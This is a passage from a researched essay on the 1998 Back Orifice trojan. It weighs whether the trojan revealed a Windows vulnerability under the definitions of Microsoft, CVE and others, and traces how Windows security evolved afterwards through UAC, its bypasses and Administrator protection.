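| CVE in 2026 | It must allow a breach of an explicit or implicit security policy | Arguable |
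| Microsoft's test for a Windows update | It must violate a protection that Microsoft has promised | No |

### Culp's definition and proper use

Scott Culp, the Microsoft security manager who e-mailed the group in August 1998, wrote an early definition for the company. Microsoft's *What IS a security vulnerability, anyway?*, a blog post by an admiring employee, quotes it. For Culp, a vulnerability was a flaw in a product that made it infeasible, "even when using the product properly", to prevent an attacker from doing at least one of the following:

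- usurping privileges on the user's system
- regulating the system's operation
- compromising data on it
- assuming trust that nobody had granted

Someone using Back Orifice could control the operation of a victim's computer, for example by restarting it, and could compromise its data by copying or deleting files. They could probably also assume ungranted trust by logging on to other machines with the victim's stored passwords. But they could not usurp privileges. Culp explained that a flaw letting an administrator change the permissions on any file would not count, because an administrator can already do that. Every Windows 98 user was in the same position as an administrator, so an attacker had no further privileges to usurp.

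An attacker needs only one item on the list, so the case depends on whether a careful user could have prevented the attack. Microsoft said people should not run programs from strangers. That advice works for someone tempted to download a mysterious file from a hacker site, but less well for someone whose friend passes on a game with Back Orifice hidden inside. Microsoft would have to argue that running an unfamiliar game is an improper use of a home computer, which is hard to do because it wrote that Windows 95 and 98 preserved consumers' freedom to choose "what software they download". If Windows was meant to let people choose software freely, a careful owner had little protection beyond an antivirus program that already recognised the file.

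The group therefore has a reasonable case under Culp's wording. He probably would not have accepted that reading, given what he wrote in 2000 about programs that people choose to run.

### Weaknesses that someone chose

Culp's sentence leaves open whether a deliberate choice can be a flaw. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reports of security problems in the company's products, later answered this question in *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*. *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that could let an attacker compromise its integrity, availability or confidentiality. The attacker could alter the product without authorization, stop people from using it, or read information they should not. The definition covers only inadvertent weaknesses. Under it, a "by-design" weakness, which results from a deliberate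 design choice, may increase a customer's risk but is not a vulnerability.

Microsoft illustrated the rule with two ciphers. If its developers choose a cipher with a 40-bit key, the product has no vulnerability, even though the protection is too weak for some purposes. If they choose a 256-bit cipher and a programming error throws away half the key, the product has one. The damaged cipher still has 128 bits of key, so the ratio between the two numbers of possible keys is

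2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26.

The cipher with the vulnerability is therefore vastly harder to break by guessing than the one without. The definition still makes some sense for the Center, which exists to find errors that Microsoft should repair, because the 256-bit cipher fails to deliver what the company intended. But the definition measures how far a product departs from its maker's intentions, and a customer who wants to know how safe the product is needs a different measure.

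Under the Center's definition, the single level of privilege in Windows 95 and 98 could not be a vulnerability, because it was there by design. Microsoft had described the systems' limited security as a balance it chose to strike for consumers. However, the definition does not support Microsoft's claim in its 1998 bulletin that Back Orifice did not expose "any security issue", which is a much wider claim than denying a vulnerability. The Center calls deliberate design choices of this sort weaknesses, and it accepts that malware and badly configured systems increase the risk to a computer.

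Microsoft's disclaimers also make the definition a poor basis for a final verdict. The company described it as an informal tool for deciding which problems deserve a security update, and said it sometimes issued bulletins for problems outside the definition. The Back Orifice bulletin looks like an early example.

### What CVE would count

CVE's *Definition*, a statement its editorial board adopted in August 1999, records that no meaning of "vulnerability" was acceptable to the entire community. The board settled on two categories instead. A universal vulnerability is a state of a computer that any ordinary security policy would treat as a problem, such as one that lets an attacker run commands as another user. An exposure is a state that only some reasonable policies would treat as a problem. The board's examples of exposures included states that let an attacker hide activities, and any capability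 that "behaves as expected, but can be easily compromised".

A computer running Back Orifice was in a universally vulnerable state, because a stranger could run commands as its owner. A clean Windows 98 machine was not in that state, and it had no restrictions on local files for anyone to get around. But the board's other term, "exposure", describes the Cult of the Dead Cow's complaint very well. The group had argued that Back Orifice used only documented functions to do what Windows was intended to do. The password storage in particular worked as expected, and the passwords were easy to take. The board had a category for this kind of problem within a year of the argument over Back Orifice.

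CVE now uses a single definition. In CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, a vulnerability is one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition adds a set of conditions or behaviours that permits the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". The rules are for numbering authorities, the companies and other bodies that decide what goes on the list, and several of them bear on Back Orifice:

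- General-purpose malicious code must not count as a vulnerability, which excludes Back Orifice.
- A product that someone has modified to make it malicious may count. A game with Back Orifice hidden inside could qualify, but then the vulnerability would be in that copy of the game.
- Insecure default settings should generally count, especially if their effects are surprising or poorly documented. Authorities may make an exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known.

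The group's strongest argument concerns the default settings. Microsoft documented the automatic storage of passwords in its handbook for network administrators, but few home users are likely to have read it. A numbering authority applying today's rules could reasonably list the setting as a vulnerability. The single level of privilege is a harder case because it was not a setting that anyone could change. It would count as a flaw only if Windows 98 had an implicit policy that a game must not collect the computer owner's passwords. Most owners probably assumed this, but Microsoft had never promised to enforce it.

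Under the same rules, changes in attitude can create new vulnerabilities, and the CVE Program gives the use of plain-text protocols as an example. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's definition. The Center had said that a browser sending an FTP session in plain text was not vulnerable, because the standard for FTP, an old method of transferring files, calls for plain text. By CVE's reasoning, an acceptable design can become a vulnerability decades later even if the code stays the same. In 1998, many people still thought of a home computer as an isolated machine.

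The vendor's opinion also carries less weight than it did in Microsoft's scheme. If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other authorities should agree. But if it decides that a publicly disclosed problem is not a vulnerability, a higher body in the programme has to make its own determination.

Microsoft's current *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* has the same title as the older text but replaces the Center's wording with a quotation from CVE. The quotation comes from a version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* that the program replaced on 8 August 2024 (CVE Program, 2024). It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" that causes harm when exploited. Under this definition, remedies typically involve changing code, but could also include changing a specification or removing functionality entirely.

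That last provision matters for Back Orifice because a feature that must be withdrawn to remedy a vulnerability may have been working exactly as its designers planned. Microsoft's current wording is therefore more favorable to the argument from design than its earlier wording was. The same CVE rules included the remark that "One person's vulnerability is another person's security hardening opportunity", and they left numbering authorities free to use another definition, so nobody is obliged to accept that argument.

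### The entry for Back Orifice

CVE did have an entry that named Back Orifice. CVE's *PROPOSAL* (1999) put candidate CAN-1999-0660 to the editorial board on 4 August 1999, exactly a year after Microsoft first published its bulletin. The proposed description was "A hacker utility or Trojan Horse is installed on a system", with NetBus (another remote-control trojan), Back Orifice and Rootkit as examples. Board members could accept a candidate, ask for changes or reject it, and one ground for rejection was that it was "not a vulnerability".

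The number was still in use in June 2000, when UC Davis filed Back Orifice under it and told readers that anyone who was connected to the network and could install programs was vulnerable. That was accurate about the danger, but it described nearly every computer owner of the period, whatever system they ran.

CVE later withdrew the entry. CIRCL's *CVE-1999-0660 (GCVE-0-1999-0660)* (2000), a copy of the record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows publication in February 2000 and rejection on 21 March 2003. The rejection date may be unreliable because the record gives the identical time for its last update. CVE said the candidate was "not about any specific product, protocol, or design" and suggested that it might belong in a separate list of configuration problems. NVD's *CVE-1999-0660 Detail* (1999), the entry in the United States government's vulnerability database,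 also calls it a configuration issue and not a software flaw. NVD gave it a severity score of 0 but noted that it could still have security implications.

The rejected CVE entry described a computer that somebody had already infected, and it applied equally to a Unix machine with a rootkit. Its rejection therefore doesn't support Microsoft's claim about Windows. To test the group's claim, someone would have had to propose the design of Windows 98 as the vulnerability. The stated reason for rejection suggests that CVE did not exclude designs in general and rejected this candidate because it named none.

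### Promises that Windows 98 did not make

Since September 2018 Microsoft has published the test it uses to decide whether a problem in Windows deserves a security update. The company asks two questions:

1. Does the problem defeat the purpose of a security boundary or a security feature?
2. Is it severe enough to meet the bar for an update?

If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance. A security boundary is a separation between code and data with different levels of trust, which Microsoft promises to enforce and to repair when someone breaks it. Only separations that Microsoft names as boundaries count. One boundary keeps each user from reading or altering another user's data without authorization. Another keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel, the core of the operating system. No boundary separates administrators from the kernel, because Microsoft already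 trusts administrators with the whole machine.

The test covers only supported versions of Windows, so applying it to Windows 98 is hypothetical. Back Orifice could read everyone's files, but Windows 98 had no boundary between users of the same computer. It could also alter the operating system, but the test protects the kernel only from programs without administrator rights, and Windows 98 had no such programs. The answer to the first question is therefore no, and Microsoft would not go on to consider severity.

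In 1998 Microsoft warned customers that an ordinary user logged on at a Windows NT machine could gain administrator rights there by running a program called sechole.exe. Microsoft called this a "Privilege Elevation vulnerability". Someone had to run sechole.exe on the machine, just as someone had to run Back Orifice, so that requirement can't explain why Back Orifice didn't reveal a vulnerability. The difference was that NT was supposed to keep ordinary users from gaining administrator rights, and sechole.exe let them do it. On Windows 98 the same attack would have been pointless, because the user already had all the rights it could provide.

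By a test based on promises, therefore, NT had a vulnerability and Windows 98 had none, although NT was better protected against hostile programs. A product can have fewer vulnerabilities under this test because its vendor promised fewer protections. The test is acceptable for deciding what to repair in the short term, since engineers can only restore a protection that already existed. But it is a bad way to compare the security of two systems, which customers choosing between Windows 98 and NT needed to do.

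If a problem fails the test, Microsoft still calls it a vulnerability and by default considers fixing it in the next version of Windows.

### Was Law 1 a law of computing?

In 2000 Culp restated Microsoft's position more memorably in *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, an essay for Microsoft's customers. Its first law is that if an attacker can persuade you to run a program, "it's not your computer anymore." Culp explained that a program does what its author wrote it to do, even if that is harmful, and that choosing to run it means handing over control. The possible consequences he listed included recorded keystrokes and a "back door" for remote control, which fairly describes Back Orifice. He compared running a program to eating a sandwich, and advised people to care about who made a program as well as who gave it to them.

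Culp said that neither Microsoft nor any other vendor could fix such problems, because "they result from the way computers work". But he called cases like these "real security problems", even though they did not come from product flaws. This was a better position than the bulletin's, which had denied any security issue.

Part of the law holds on any computer. A malicious program can misuse the contents of any file that a person lets it read. No patch can prevent this, because a computer cannot detect the intent behind a program.

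The headline says the whole computer is lost, but Culp's explanation is narrower. He wrote that a program can do anything "up to the limits of what you yourself can do". On Windows 98, those limits covered the entire machine. An ordinary user of NT or Unix could lose their own files to a hostile program while the operating system and other people's files stayed out of its reach.

The essay's next law reflects the same difference. Under Law 2, a computer is lost if an attacker can alter its operating system, and Culp told readers to protect the system files and the registry. This warning would add little if running a hostile program always meant losing the whole computer, since the attacker could already alter anything. It makes sense on a system where an ordinary program cannot change those files. Windows 98 users had no way to protect the system files or the registry from a program that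 was already running.

Jesper Johansson confirmed this account of Windows 98 in *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*, a 2008 column for Microsoft's TechNet Magazine. He wrote that NT 4.0 had a "very solid underlying security model", but that using it as an administrator reduced its protection to the level of Windows 98. In *Part 2*, published the following month, he still concluded that the first three laws held up "pretty well". Law 1 certainly held up as practical advice, because people who refuse strange programs avoid a great deal of trouble on any system.

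Microsoft eventually softened the wording. Microsoft's *Ten Immutable Laws Of Security (Version 2.0)* added "solely", making the phrase "not solely your computer anymore", and Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* keeps that word. The revision allows for an attacker who controls only part of the machine, which separate accounts had made possible long before 2000.

Even Culp's narrower version depends on a design choice. A program gets all its user's rights only if the operating system grants them, and a designer can make the system grant fewer. Microsoft's current list of boundaries includes a sandbox, which keeps a program away from data outside it unless the program has been granted access. A vendor can therefore reduce the harm from a program that someone was persuaded to run, though the person may still be persuaded to grant it more access. So Law 1 combines a real limit on what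 software can determine with a description of how Windows 98 treated programs.

### What separate accounts would have prevented

Much of the Cult of the Dead Cow's argument rests on the comparison with Unix and NT, so we should check how much those systems would have helped. Suppose someone using an account without administrator rights runs a trojan like Back Orifice written for their system. Suppose also that the administrator has set sensible permissions and that the trojan has no exploit to raise its privileges.

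| What the trojan tries to do | Windows 98 | Ordinary account on NT or Unix |
|---|---|---|
| Read, alter or delete the user's own files | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Send those files to someone else | Succeeds, unless a firewall blocks it | Succeeds, unless a firewall blocks it |
| Start again when that user logs on | Succeeds | Usually succeeds |
| Read other users' private files | Succeeds | Fails |
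| Replace parts of the operating system | Succeeds | Fails |

The accounts protect the system and its other users. This is a substantial benefit in an office or a university, where one careless person could otherwise endanger everyone on a shared machine. The accounts also make cleanup easier, because an administrator can search for the trojan with tools that it could not have altered.

Separate user accounts help less when only one person uses the computer. The trojan runs under the same account that owns that person's letters, financial records and photographs, so it can read and send all of them. Separate accounts mostly protect the operating system, which the owner can reinstall from a disc, and not the personal files, which the owner cannot take back once a stranger has copied them.

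Experience with NT suggests that its protection was modest. In September 1998 ISS X-Force reported that NetBus worked on NT as well as on Windows 95 and 98, so business customers already faced remote-control trojans ten months before Back Orifice 2000. Many of them also used NT as administrators, which lost them most of the protection listed in the right-hand column. Moving to NT would have reduced the damage at a well-run company but might not have helped a careless one much.

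The hackers proposed controlling each program's access to the disk and the registry. This would have gone further than separate accounts, because it could have stopped a game from reading the letters of the user who ran it. The usual permissions on Unix and NT did not prevent that, because a program had all the rights of its user. The group's best idea for protecting people was therefore a criticism of most operating systems of the time. Windows 95 and 98 differed from the others only in lacking privilege levels.

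Microsoft could rightly say that Back Orifice revealed no bug in Windows to patch, and that a trojan could steal a user's files on Unix too. But Microsoft was also selling NT, which could limit what a program controlled, so it could not fairly claim that Back Orifice exposed no security issue or that full control by any program was simply how computers worked. The Cult of the Dead Cow was right that the design of Windows 95 and 98 made a trojan more damaging than it needed to be. Microsoft knew how to build the missing protection, since NT had it, though the need for compatibility with older versions of Windows may have made it harder to bring to home users. Even so, an account system like the one in Unix or NT would not have kept a home user's letters from whoever sent the trojan.

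## How did the program reach people who had not chosen it?

Microsoft told users of Windows 95 and 98 in its bulletin that they were "not at risk" from Back Orifice if they followed safe computing practices, including refusing software from unknown and untrusted sources. This assurance would be false if careful users could end up with the program anyway, and true but of little use if hardly anyone was that careful. There is some evidence on both points, but no figure from the time reliably measures how many computers had Back Orifice on them.

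### Downloads, scans and victims

The largest numbers are for downloads. The Cult of the Dead Cow counted at least 35,000 in the first five days, through the night of 7 August 1998. By July 1999 the group put the total at 300,000, including copies from mirror sites. If the two counts are comparable, downloads averaged about 7,000 a day at first and about 800 a day over the next eleven months.

The download counts mostly measure curiosity about the program, not how many machines were infected. Someone could download it once and infect a hundred machines, but most people who downloaded it probably infected nobody, except perhaps themselves. Frank Knobbe, a security consultant, told ESJ that he feared "every John Doe" would test it on his company's network.

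ISS X-Force had more direct but limited evidence for the "dramatic increase" in compromises that it announced in an alert on 10 September 1998. The company had received over fifty e-mails from people who wanted help with machines compromised by Back Orifice or a similar program, NetBus. A Back Orifice plug-in could also make a machine announce itself in a public chat channel called #bo_owned, and ISS analysts had seen many machines do so. ISS gave no number for those machines and no figure for the months before the release. The alert's synopsis calls the increase "dramatic", but the main text mentions only "an increase". The alert also recommended a product that ISS sold for detecting Back Orifice.

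NetBus was the older of the two programs, dated to March 1998 by Anderson (2000) in a UC Davis catalogue entry. It could do most of what Back Orifice did and could also listen through the computer's microphone. Anyone could get past its password by changing a 0 to a 1 in the login message. ISS wrote that hackers had only recently begun to use NetBus widely, so the publicity about Back Orifice may have drawn attention to its rival. NetBus's earlier release supports Sir Dystic's claim that such tools already existed, but the timing of its spread suggests that the group helped to spread a program it had not written.

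The CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, collected reports of break-ins. Its *CERT Summary CS-98.08* (1998) describes daily reports of intruders scanning networks for Back Orifice and NetBus, but only occasional reports of machines that had either program. *CERT Summary CS-99-01* (1999) gives much the same account two months later. The scans did not infect computers, because they could only find those where someone had already installed a server.

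The reports do not establish that infections were rare, because they came from sites where somebody was watching the network, and a scan is easy to see in a log. On a home computer, Back Orifice hid from the owner, who probably would not have known whom to tell. One busy intruder could also produce reports from many sites.

Two IBM researchers tried asking people directly. Gordon and Chess, in *Attitude Adjustment*, report that more than half of about 200 delegates at an antivirus conference in October 1998 had suffered virus attacks in the past year, but none reported a trojan attack. The researchers thought their samples were probably too small to settle anything, and a short calculation shows why. If 1.5% of a population were victims, the chance that 200 people picked at random would include none of them is

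0.985^200 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

A result of zero therefore does not firmly rule out a rate of 1.5%, which would mean 150,000 victims for every ten million Windows users. The delegates were also far from a random sample. Most were security staff or worked for antivirus companies, so they were less likely than other people to run a strange program.

This evidence is consistent with a few thousand victims or a few hundred thousand. The victims certainly included the Mindspring customers in the FBI's files.

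### Programs that people ran

The simplest way to plant Back Orifice was to e-mail someone the server program with a story that persuaded them to run it. A better way was to hide it in something they wanted. ISS X-Force described two add-ons that did this. Silk Rope joined the server to almost any existing program, and Saran Wrap put it inside an ordinary installer. Indiana University's *What is Back Orifice?* warned that Back Orifice could arrive as part of "practically any software installation".

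BoSniffer, a copy of Back Orifice disguised as a cure for it, exploited people's fear of the program. Someone who ran bosniffer.exe may well have been trying to be careful. ISS told people to be wary of fixes from untrusted sources, but someone who had only just heard of the problem could hardly know which sources to trust. CERT Coordination Center (1999) warned of a similar trick, a fake Internet Explorer upgrade in a message that did not come from Microsoft. Microsoft had told customers to keep their software up to date, and a person who installed the fake upgrade could have believed they were following that advice.

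Reputable sources were not always safe either. In January 1999 someone placed a trojan in util-linux, a standard package of Linux tools, on at least one public download server. The Cult of the Dead Cow unknowingly released CD-ROMs of Back Orifice 2000 at DEF CON that carried CIH, a virus that could wipe a hard disk. The Irish Times' *Textbites* quotes a spokesman who blamed the duplicating machine and admitted, "We screwed up." Neither incident spread the original Back Orifice, but both show that advice to trust the source had limits, since a home user's friends could also pass on an infected file without noticing.

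The best-documented victims of Back Orifice are several students at a large American university. Knudsen (2002), in *Tracking the Back Orifice Trojan On a University Network*, reports that an Australian mail host complained in February 2001 that it was receiving tens of thousands of messages from the university, all to one account and with the subject line "Ownership Announcement". A Back Orifice plug-in on the students' computers was trying to e-mail the computers' addresses to the intruder, and it kept trying because the host had suspended the intruder's account. The plug-in's first version tried again every ten seconds. Three people took eight days to trace and remove the infections.

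Knudsen never found the file that had brought Back Orifice in, because the program removes the evidence when it installs itself. Knudsen thought the most likely source was a program disguised as a film, song or game and shared on the dormitory network. The university's firewall blocked most connections from outside, but it did not protect students from one another. If the intruder's mailbox had still worked, each computer would have sent its message once and stopped, and the university might never have known. This is another reason to doubt that reported cases are a good guide to the total.

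### Routes that did not depend on a decision

On 27 July 1998, a week before the release of Back Orifice, Microsoft published patches for a flaw in its e-mail programs. An attacker could send an attachment with an extremely long name, which caused a buffer overflow, as in the NetMeeting attack. According to Microsoft (1998), the attack worked in Outlook Express only if the user tried to open the attachment. Outlook 98 users did not have to open the attachment or even the message, because the overflow occurred when the program tried to download it. An attacker could therefore have installed Back Orifice on the computer of someone who had never opened a suspicious file.

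There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw this way. On 29 July Microsoft called such an attack possible "although difficult", and said no customers had been affected. CERT Coordination Center (1998) had received no reports of a successful attack when it published its advisory. Some other e-mail programs, including Netscape's, had similar flaws. But the makers of Eudora said their current versions checked the length of attachment names, so this was an ordinary mistake that programmers could avoid.

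Microsoft's patches of 27 July did not stop every version of the attack, and the company released updated ones on 11 August. On 4 August, when Microsoft first told careful users that they were not at risk, someone with Outlook 98 could have refused all unknown software, installed every available patch and still been exposed, though the risk was probably small.

The program could also arrive through file sharing. Windows runs whatever is in its startup folder when the user logs on, so an intruder who could write to a shared disk could put the trojan there and wait for the owner to log on, as Knudsen describes. InternetNews' *Study* reports that Shake Communications, an Australian security firm, scanned a major provider's dial-up customers for six weeks in 1998 and found that 70% had some kind of file sharing that hackers could exploit. The scan did not look for Back Orifice, and the article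 does not give the number of machines where a stranger could write to the disk, which this attack requires. Microsoft could fairly call open file sharing an unsafe habit, but people who left a disk open had not chosen to install the program.

| Route | What the victim had to do | Evidence that it delivered Back Orifice |
|---|---|---|
| Server hidden in another program | Run the program | Probable source of the university infections |
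| BoSniffer | Run a supposed removal tool | ISS X-Force reported it in circulation |
| Open file sharing | Log on as usual | Knudsen lists it as a common route but gives no case |
| Outlook Express flaw | Try to open an attachment | None found |
| Outlook 98 flaw | Collect e-mail | None found |

### What the e-mail worms showed about users

Back Orifice is a poor test of whether people can refuse a strange program, because nobody knows how many received it and deleted it. The next few years brought a larger test in e-mail worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Melissa, in March 1999, was a set of instructions inside a Word document. When someone opened the document, Melissa used Outlook to mail it to the first fifty entries in that person's address book. ILOVEYOU, in May 2000, was a script in an attachment that posed as a love letter, and it also mailed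 itself to the victim's contacts.

Both worms arrived in messages from people the recipients knew, so a warning about unknown sources did not clearly apply. Melissa's victims may not have thought they were running a program. Gordon and Chess explain that the original version of Word's macro system let any document run instructions that could do anything to the computer, though later versions warned the user first.

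People kept opening disguised attachments even after a lot of publicity. *Prosecution of Author of "Kournikova" Virus* (Lambers, 2001) reports that a virus disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova infected hundreds of thousands of computers from 12 February 2001. Victims set it off by double-clicking the attachment. Many of them had probably heard warnings about attachments, since ILOVEYOU had spread nine months earlier.

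Large totals like this do not mean that most people clicked. Suppose each infected computer sends the worm to n people, and a fraction p of them run it. Each infection then causes np new ones, and the worm keeps growing as long as np is greater than 1. Melissa sent itself to 50 addresses, so the threshold was

p = 1/50 = 2%.

The worm could spread even if about 49 recipients in every 50 did the right thing. (The real threshold was somewhat higher, because some recipients already had the worm or did not use Outlook.)

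Back Orifice did not copy itself. If an attacker sent it to 1,000 people and 2% of them ran it, the attacker would get 20 victims and would then have to find more people to send it to. The group's decision not to make the program spread by itself therefore probably limited the number of victims more than users' caution did.

In August 1999 Schneier wrote that an attacker could ask a victim to install Back Orifice, and that a third worm, ExploreZip, "did exactly that". Taken literally, this is wrong. ExploreZip arrived in what looked like a reply to an e-mail the victim had sent, with a request to open an attachment. The attachment was the worm itself, which destroyed documents, not Back Orifice. Schneier may have meant only that many people had installed something harmful when asked to, which is true and is all his argument needed.

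### How much protection did the installation step give?

The need to install Back Orifice gave careful users real protection. CERT, which had no stake in the dispute, agreed with Microsoft that users had to install such programs themselves or be tricked into installing them. It advised people to install software only from trusted sources and to scan anything new for viruses. Someone who did both, kept file sharing closed and installed patches promptly would have been hard to reach, except during the days in August when Outlook 98 had an unpatched flaw.

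A company got much less protection from the same step, because an intruder needed only one employee to make a mistake. If each of 100 employees has a 2% chance of running a disguised trojan, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them runs it is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

One such mistake was enough to begin the indirect attack on NT servers that Bovee had described.

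## Did Microsoft later change what a program may do on Windows?

In August 1998, Cult of the Dead Cow asked for a version of Windows that let people control each program's access to the disk and the registry. Over the next 28 years, Microsoft took administrator rights away from most running programs and made unfamiliar programs harder to start, but it has been much slower to provide the control the group asked for. As of December 2026, an ordinary Windows program can still usually read its user's documents without the user's approval.

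### Attachments, Windows XP and a memo

In June 2000, a month after the ILOVEYOU worm, Microsoft released an update that made Outlook block attachments that could run as programs, such as .exe and .vbs files. The recipient could not override the block. This would have stopped someone from e-mailing the Back Orifice server or BoSniffer to an Outlook user, but not from putting the same file on a website or hiding it in a shared game. The update also did not cover Outlook Express, which many home users had. It did, however, take a choice away from users, although Microsoft had defended the limited security of Windows 98 partly by pointing to consumers' freedom of choice.

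In 2001 Windows XP moved home users to the NT line of Windows, which supported more than one level of privilege. But the accounts people created when they set up a home PC were administrator accounts, so a trojan still got the whole machine. Microsoft admitted in *Using a Least-Privileged User Account*, a TechNet article from before the release of Windows Vista, that most Windows systems did not follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the rights it needs. Directions on Microsoft (2006), an analysis service that follows the company, reported that this was because many Windows applications assumed the user was an administrator, and Microsoft said it had to balance security against keeping them working.

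Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told employees in a January 2002 memo called *Trustworthy Computing* to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Windows developers then stopped most other work for about two months to look for flaws in their code. Back Orifice did not exploit a flaw, so fixing flaws would not have hindered it once it was running, though it might have removed some ways to get it onto a computer.

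### User Account Control

Windows Vista, which reached home users in January 2007, took administrator rights away from programs that did not need them. Microsoft TechNet's *Applying the Principle of Least Privilege to Windows Vista* explained that every program run from a full administrator account has full administrator privileges, and so does any malware that exploits one of those programs. In 1999, Schneier had made much the same complaint about Windows 95 and 98.

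The new feature was User Account Control (UAC). When an administrator logged on, Windows created two tokens, which are records of a running program's rights. One token gave full rights and the other limited rights. Programs normally got the limited token, and Windows asked the user for consent before giving a program the full one.

UAC would have hindered the original Back Orifice, which would have needed administrator rights to copy itself into the Windows system directory. But its author could fairly easily have adapted it to install itself in the user's own folders and start when that user logged on. That version would not have triggered a prompt, and it could still have read the user's files and recorded most of their typing. A trojan could also have been hidden in a game's installer. Installers often ask for administrator rights for legitimate reasons, so a person who wanted the game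 would probably have agreed.

UAC also had a design weakness, because the limited and full tokens belonged to the same account and shared its folders and its part of the registry. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), written for MORSE, a Microsoft team that reviews Windows features for security, described how intruders used this. Event Viewer, a program that displays system records, looked in the user's part of the registry to find out which program to open next. A hostile program with limited rights could name a program of its choice there, and Event Viewer would start it with full rights. No prompt appeared, because in Windows 7 Microsoft had exempted some of its own programs to reduce the number of prompts.

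Microsoft soon stopped treating UAC as a security boundary, a status that would have committed the company to fixing every way around it. In *Windows Security Boundaries*, a talk for Microsoft's technical audience, Russinovich said that application compatibility and user experience made boundaries hard to define. Microsoft's current criteria for security updates still list UAC among the features whose bypasses the company does not fix by default.

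That decision affected what outsiders reported. James Forshaw, a researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, had known for years about a possible way around UAC. He had never found a practical use for it, and he wrote that there was "no point reporting it" because UAC was not a boundary. By January 2026, a public collection of UAC bypasses listed 81 techniques. Microsoft had fixed some, but others still worked on the latest version of Windows 11.

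### Johansson's return to Law 1

In 2008 Johansson asked whether Vista had overturned Culp's first law, that a computer is no longer yours if an attacker persuades you to run a program on it. He pointed to new boundaries, including one that kept code in Internet Explorer from affecting the rest of the system. But he thought the law still held, because it was "really about vulnerabilities in people". An attacker who can persuade someone to run a program can probably persuade them to give it administrator rights. Even without those rights, the program can read the person's bank files, love letters and company documents. Johansson concluded that privileges hardly matter if "your computer" means the information on it.

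This describes Vista well and explains why UAC would have given a home user only modest protection from a trojan like Back Orifice. It is weaker as an argument that the law is immutable. A program that someone ran on Vista could read the love letters because Vista let every program read whatever its user could read, and the hackers had asked Microsoft to change that. Johansson mentioned a sandbox in Microsoft's .NET software that confined the code inside it, so he knew that a system could treat programs differently. He also acknowledged that some readers had taken the laws as a way for Microsoft to avoid fixing problems, and that people had used the third law, on physical access, to dismiss several vulnerability reports.

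Microsoft's last edit to the law replaced "bad guy" with "bad actor" and kept the softer wording "not solely your computer anymore". Microsoft did not say why it had added "solely".

### Deciding which programs may start

From 2012, Windows 8 also checked programs downloaded from the internet before they ran. Its SmartScreen feature compared them with Microsoft's records of what other people had run and warned the user about any that were unfamiliar. It could therefore catch recompiled copies of Back Orifice 2000 that antivirus products did not recognise, although the user could still choose to run them.

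Smart App Control, which Microsoft added to Windows 11 in 2022, is stricter. It blocks a program unless Microsoft's online service predicts that it is safe or it has a valid signature from a trusted publisher. It would probably block a newly compiled, unsigned copy of Back Orifice. For years, though, people generally had to reinstall Windows to turn the feature on. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) lists the end of that requirement among the year's changes.

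Both features enforce Microsoft's 1998 advice about unknown sources and signatures. The Cult of the Dead Cow had wanted Windows to let unfamiliar programs run but limit what they could access.

Windows does have features of that kind, but they give only partial protection. Since 2012 developers have been able to put a program in a sandbox called AppContainer, and Microsoft promises to fix breaches of it, but a trojan's author would not use one. In 2017 Microsoft added Controlled Folder Access to counter ransomware, which encrypts people's files and demands payment. The feature is off by default. It stops untrusted programs from changing files in chosen folders, but not from reading those files and sending them to a stranger.

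### Administrator protection

Microsoft's most serious attempt to repair UAC is Administrator protection. It replaces the two tokens of one account with two separate accounts. For a user called BobFoo, Windows creates a hidden administrator account called admin_BobFoo, which has no password and which only certain system processes can log on to. A program then gets administrator rights as follows:

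1. BobFoo signs in, and his programs run with limited rights.
2. A program asks for administrator rights, and Windows asks BobFoo to approve, for example with a fingerprint or a PIN.
3. Windows logs on to admin_BobFoo and gives the program a token from that account.
4. When the program ends, Windows destroys the token.

The hidden account has its own folders and its own part of the registry, so the Event Viewer trick no longer works. Microsoft also almost entirely removed the exemption for its own programs, which means users see more prompts. The MORSE team tried 79 known UAC bypasses against the new design and found that it fully or partly blocked all but one.

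Microsoft invited Forshaw to examine a preview version, and he found nine ways to silently gain full administrator rights. Some were old UAC bypasses that still worked. He described one at length, a technique he had earlier not bothered to report but that the new design had made practical.

The attack depended on how Windows finds the C: drive. Windows first looks in a private directory that belongs to the current logon session, then in a directory that all sessions share. Anyone who can write to a session's private directory can therefore redirect C: to a location they control. Under UAC, the administrator's session already had this directory by the time an intruder arrived, and the intruder could not write to it. Administrator protection starts a new session for each approved program, and Windows does not create the directory until a program first accesses it. A hostile program could get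 Windows to start an administrator's program without a prompt, then access the directory before that program did. Windows would create the directory with the limited user as its owner. The hostile program could then set up a false C: drive, and the administrator's program would load the intruder's code from it.

Forshaw traced the problem to five separate Windows behaviours, each reasonable enough on its own, and did not blame Microsoft for missing it. A later post, Google Project Zero (2026), discussed UI Access, a permission that lets accessibility software send messages to the windows of more trusted programs. It described a slightly noisy method by which a program with this permission could raise itself to the trust level of an administrator's program by restarting 255 times.

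Microsoft fixed all nine bypasses, having told Forshaw in advance that it would fix what he found. This supports its promise to take breaches of the new feature seriously. Forshaw's wider criticism was that Microsoft had made small changes to UAC and so inherited almost 20 years of bypasses that it had left unfixed. Microsoft's narrow promise in 2007 had let it postpone work, some of which it had to do in 2025.

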